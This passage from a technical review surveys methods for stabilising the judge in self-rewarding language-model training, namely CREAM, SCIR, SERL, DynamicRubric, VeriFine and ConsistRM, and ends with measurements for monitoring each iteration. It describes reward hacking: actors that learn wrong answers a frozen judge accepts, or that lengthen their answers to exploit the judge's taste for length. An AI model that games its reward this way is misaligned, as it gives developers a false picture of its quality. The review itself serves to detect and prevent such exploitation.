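Freezing the judge preserved its accuracy but barely helped the actor. Slow updates helped the actor much more, which Sarr attributes to it having longer to explore before its answers narrowed. Adding the small correction helped a little further. Sarr likens the correction to Meta-Rewarding, but Wu and colleagues' meta-judge had no true labels.

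Part of the benefit of slow updates may be luck. One of the five basic runs got stuck at a much lower quality than the others. Averaging several judges fixed that run but did not raise the level the better runs reached, so a normal run probably ends near 1.75. If so, up to half of the 0.32 gain from slow updates could come from avoiding bad runs. Sarr also reported only the best setting of each remedy, which makes them all look more effective.

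This experiment comes from a blog post and involves no language, and its result conflicts with other evidence on slow updates. In Chen and Pan's image generator, a judge that slowly followed the actor did worse than a frozen one. The last row of the table is more informative because it shows that the judge had been limiting the actor, which went far beyond the plateau with true labels.

### Comparing each judge with the one before it

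Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, use the previous version of the model as a second judge. They worry that a judge has to pick a winner even when two answers are about equally good, and that DPO then treats this nearly random choice as certain.

The models used in CREAM, with about 7 billion parameters, were poor at writing verdicts, so CREAM scores an answer by its implicit reward, the logarithm of the ratio $h(y)$ in the DPO loss, with the initial model as the reference. The current model writes five answers to each prompt, and the current and previous models both rank them. $C$ is the share of answer pairs that the two models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Five answers make ten pairs, so if the models agree on eight, that prompt contributes 0.8. CREAM computes $C$ from Kendall's $\tau$, a standard rank correlation, as $(\tau+1)/2$.

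The top- and bottom-ranked answers become the preference pair, and training minimizes

$$C\,\ell(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\ell(y_l, y_w),$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss and the second term has the winner and loser swapped. Ordinary DPO always gains by widening the gap between the two answers. With $C$ at 0.8, the loss is lowest when the model's implied preference for the winner is 80%, and going further costs something. Because a single $C$ applies to the whole round, CREAM doesn't single out the doubtful pairs. It makes the model less sure of all of them.

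Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3 on five benchmarks with answer keys, covering science, common sense and grade-school mathematics. M1 is the model after ordinary fine-tuning, and each later version adds one more round of self-rewarding.

| Average accuracy | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

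The ordinary loop here also used the implicit reward, so it differs slightly from Yuan and colleagues' loop. But this is still one of the clearest records of a self-rewarding loop getting worse on an external check, and CREAM prevented nearly all of the decline. Replacing the measured $C$ with a hand-picked constant gave only 81.3% at M3, so measuring $C$ seems to matter.

In the first round, though, $C$ averaged only 0.39. When $C$ is below 0.5, the loss gives more weight to the swapped pair, so CREAM was gently training the model towards the answers its own judge had ranked last. Accuracy still rose by 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary loop, which trained in the opposite direction. The judge's choice of winners therefore can't have been the main cause of the improvement in that round. In later rounds $C$ stayed above 0.8.

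Results with Llama 2, a weaker model, show the limits of the method. After two rounds, the ordinary loop had dropped from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM had risen slightly to 50.5%. A loop that took its rewards from an outside reward model and the benchmarks' training labels reached 59.4%. CREAM prevented the decline caused by the weak judge, but it couldn't add information the judge lacked.

### Two judgments from one set of weights

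After DPO, a model can judge an answer in two ways, by writing a verdict or through its implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran an ordinary self-rewarding loop on Mistral-7B and found that the two methods picked different winners on 48–52% of pairs. The methods would disagree about that often if one of them were guessing, and the written verdicts do seem to have been roughly guesses, since they were right only about half the time on RewardBench, a labelled test of reward models.

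Their method, SCIR, trains the two to agree. Let $P$ be the probabilities that the implicit reward gives to each answer being better, and $Q$ the written judge's probabilities. The consistency loss is

$$\mathbb{1}[P>0.7]\,\big(D(Q\,\|\,\bar P) + H(Q)\big) + \mathbb{1}[Q>0.7]\,\big(D(P\,\|\,\bar Q) + H(P)\big).$$

$D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and a bar marks the set that training treats as a fixed target. Each half counts only if the larger probability in the target exceeds 0.7, so training moves one judge towards the other only when the other is confident. $H$ is entropy, which is highest at 50–50. Without the entropy term, the two judges could agree perfectly by always answering 50–50.

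At every training step, both judges relabel each pair, and DPO uses only the pairs on which they pick the same winner. To reduce bias, SCIR averages the written verdict over two prompt wordings and both answer orders.

Over three iterations with SCIR, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. The ordinary loop ended at 10.7%, about where it began, and a loop with a strong outside reward model reached 15.9%. SCIR combines a consistency loss with DPO on the agreed pairs, and in the last round each of these alone produced more than 60% of the gain.

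Accuracy on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate and to training prompts unlike those tests. The evidence for the improvement therefore comes from other language models' judgments of the answers, without confirmation from an answer key. The answers also doubled in length, though the win rate adjusts for this.

### Rewarding verdicts that fit together

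Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, reward the judge for being coherent. The model writes four answers to a prompt, which make six pairs, and judges each pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is based on its share of wins over these 24 verdicts. Each verdict then earns a reward of its own:

$$R_J = \text{sign}\big(R_A(\text{winner}) - R_A(\text{loser})\big),$$

where $R_A$ is the reward of an answer. A verdict gets +1 if the answer it chose also ranks higher overall, −1 if that answer ranks lower, and 0 if the two are level. An algorithm adapted from GRPO trains the same weights on the answers and the verdicts together.

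Suppose one of four biographies reads beautifully but gets the subject's birthplace wrong. Most verdicts favour it, so it ranks first. One verdict goes to a plainer biography because of the mistake. That verdict gets −1, and the model becomes less likely to write verdicts like it. If most verdicts had accounted for the mistake, the same rule would have given −1 to those that didn't. Rewarding coherence strengthens whatever tendencies the judge already has, much as majority voting does for answers.

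SERL also guards against long answers. It counts a comparison only if the two answers differ in length by no more than about 20%, and it gives a shorter winner more credit. Without this rule, summaries quickly grew past 1,000 tokens, compared with about 600 with it. When the team stopped swapping the order of the answers, the judge began to favour the second one.

In the conference version by Ou and colleagues, SERL raised Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.37% to 59.90%. Meta-Rewarding reached 54.73% on the same model at its best iteration, but the team had removed its initial fine-tuning data so that no method had outside labels. Without the reward for verdicts, SERL reached only 54.50%, so training the judge accounts for most of the gain.

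The average reward for verdicts rose from 0.45 to 0.6. If there were no ties, the share of verdicts matching the overall ranking rose from about 73% to 80%. This reward measures only how often the judge agreed with itself, though Ou and colleagues take the result as a sign that the judge was reliable. The evidence that it judged better is indirect, because it comes from GPT-4 preferring the answers of an actor trained with that judge.

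### Updating the standard along with the actor

CREAM, SCIR and SERL are all designed to keep the judge steady. But the judge may also need to change, because answers become harder to tell apart as the actor improves. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from a team at Tsinghua University and Tencent, starts from the observation that once every answer is clear and helpful, a rubric that scores clarity and helpfulness gives them all the same score.

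DynamicRubric uses three separate models. The actor writes a set of answers, a generator reads them and writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5, and a frozen verifier checks every answer against every criterion. An answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. The generator earns a reward for criteria that separate the answers:

$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m\,\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m},$$

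where $w_m$ is the weight of criterion $m$ and $\bar v_m$ is the share of answers that meet it. A criterion that two of four answers meet contributes 0.25, and one that all four meet contributes nothing.

If the verifier reversed every yes and no, $\bar v_m$ would become $1-\bar v_m$ and the worst answer would rank first, but this reward would stay the same. The team therefore added seven ranked "anchor" answers per prompt from an existing dataset. The generator writes its criteria from the actor's answers alone, and gets a second reward if those criteria also put the anchors in the right order.

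The anchors mattered less than this argument suggests. Over six tests of judging, the trained generator's accuracy averaged 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the anchors and 52.7% without the reward for separation. Before training, it averaged about 38%. That starting score is low partly because ties apparently count as errors, since the untrained model scored below 50% on one test with only two options. Much of the improvement could therefore come from breaking ties, using an ability to recognize the better answer that the model had before training. A longer run might not preserve that ability.

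To test whether the standard has to be updated as the actor improves, the team continued training an improved actor under two generators. One had trained on the original actor's answers, and the other had also trained on the improved actor's. The updated generator led to larger gains on all four writing and instruction benchmarks. The trained actors also improved on mathematics, science and coding tests with known answers, so the gains weren't only a matter of taste. But the generator, verifier and actor have separate weights, so the design rules out judge rewriting.

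Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, bring people back whenever the judge stops being useful. Their system, VeriFine, trains a model to reason about driving scenes from video. A second, fixed evaluator with access to human reference answers scores the actor on 2,134 scenarios, and the system watches for two signs of trouble. One is a plateau in those scores. The other is a large gap

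$$G_t = |\Delta R_t - \Delta P_t|,$$

where $\Delta R_t$ is the latest change in the judge's reward and $\Delta P_t$ is the change on the fixed check. If the reward rises by 5 points and the check by 1, the gap is 4.

When either sign appears, human experts score cases where the judge was uncertain or inconsistent, or where a mistake would matter most. An AI agent then revises the judge's rubric until the judge's scores match the experts' more closely, and brings the remaining disagreements back to the experts, who can also change their own scores. Earlier cases stay in the calibration set so fixing a new fault doesn't bring back an old one.

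The first-round judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on the first set of test scenarios, but only 0.07 on a later set chosen to be harder. After recalibration, the correlation on the harder set rose to 0.74. The drop to 0.07 shows that a judge can do well on old cases and poorly on new ones, though it doesn't measure the judge's overall accuracy because the later set was deliberately difficult. Over three rounds, the actor's score from the fixed evaluator rose from 60.6 to 71.6 out of 100.

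| Method | What it holds steady | Outside information used in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| CREAM | Rankings by successive models | None |
| SCIR | Agreement between written verdicts and implicit reward | None |
| SERL | Agreement of each verdict with the overall ranking | None |
| DynamicRubric | The verifier's weights and the order of the anchors | Ranked answers |
| VeriFine | A fixed evaluator and earlier calibration cases | New human scores |

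Two systems described earlier also belong with the last two rows: Chen and Pan's locked judge with occasional outside scores, and Kimi K2's critic, which keeps learning from tasks with checkable answers.

### Consistency is not correctness

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that always prefers the longer answer agrees with its previous version and never contradicts itself, but it may be wrong half the time. A frozen judge is the extreme case because it never changes, yet actors in the GSM8K experiments learned to produce wrong answers that frozen judges accepted.

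Agreement between judges is more informative when they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges are each right on 70% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every pair but are right on only 70%. If each judge is right on only 40% of pairs and their mistakes are independent, keeping the pairs on which they agree lowers accuracy to 31%.

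Successive versions of one model are likely to share most of their mistakes, as are two ways of questioning the same weights. Training them to agree makes their agreement even weaker evidence that they are right, because the training itself produces it. In CREAM, two successive judges ordered 92% of pairs the same way, but neither was more than 70% accurate on labelled pairs. If both figures applied to the same pairs, the judges would both be wrong on at least 26% of them.

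Even so, there is evidence that consistency can help a judge that is already better than chance. CREAM's results were scored against answer keys, so a consistent but mistaken judge couldn't have inflated them. In the SCIR experiments, pairs on which the two internal judges agreed had more accurate labels than either judge produced alone. With the stronger of the two starting models, that accuracy rose over the iterations under SCIR and fell in the ordinary loop.

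The most direct test is *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a judge on unlabelled pairs of answers. The judge gives eight verdicts on each pair, each −1 for the first answer or +1 for the second. The method adds their average to the average label that the pair received in earlier rounds, and the sign of the total becomes the new label. For example, if five of the eight verdicts now favour the second answer, their average is +0.25. If the average of the earlier labels is −1, the total is −0.75 and the first answer remains the winner. Verdicts that match the label earn a reward, with a small bonus if their explanations resemble those given for the other verdicts.

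On five labelled benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 70.9% to 73.5%. Reinforcement learning with human labels reached 72.5%, and a simple majority vote reached 71.7%. So training a judge to agree with itself can make it more accurate, and retaining its earlier verdicts seems to help.

However, Liang and colleagues trained only the judge, so no actor was learning to exploit its mistakes. Stable mistakes do the most damage when an actor is learning, because it can exploit the same mistake at every step, and a consistency rule keeps that mistake in place. Making the judge commit to its own answer first addresses the problem more directly, but only where answers can be matched. For essays and advice, only outside information can show that a settled preference is wrong.

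### What to measure at each iteration

None of these remedies removes the need for monitoring. A developer can check for the main faults with a few measurements, provided they save each checkpoint and keep any labelled data used in the measurements out of training.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a fixed probe | It rises | Leniency |
| Share of labelled probe pairs that the judge orders correctly | It falls | Loss of discrimination |
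| External check on fresh answers from the current actor | It stalls or falls while an unchanged judge's scores rise | Exploitation |
| Judge's agreement with the external check on those fresh answers | It falls while probe accuracy holds | A judge that has fallen behind the actor |
| Tie rate and share of top scores | Either rises | Scores too bunched to give a training signal |
| Average answer length | It rises with no gain on the external check | Exploitation of a taste for length |
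| Variety of answers, within and across prompts | It falls sharply | Collapse onto a few answers |

The first two rows can share one set of labelled answers, rescored under the same conditions every time. It also helps to add a new block of recent answers every few iterations and report it separately, since VeriFine's first judge would have looked sound if tested only on its original cases.

Fresh answers take more work because somebody has to mark them each time. With 400 answers per iteration marked right or wrong and accuracy near 50%, the difference between two iterations has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a fall of less than 7 points may be due to chance. Using the same prompts each time usually reduces this error. Checking after every iteration also produces more false alarms, which Li's betting method limits.

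In loops that compare answers in pairs, a developer can count how often the verdict changes when the answers swap places, instead of tracking the share of top scores. This would have revealed the SERL judge's bias toward the second answer.

Developers need to check that answers vary between prompts, as well as between answers to the same prompt, to catch the kind of collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. For essays, they can count repeated openings and phrases.

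If the self-score and the external check diverge, scoring the new answers with the previous judge helps the developer choose a fix. If the previous judge gives much lower scores than the current one, the developer can restore the old weights. If it scores the answers just as highly, restoring the old weights won't help, and the developer needs a better judge or some outside labels.
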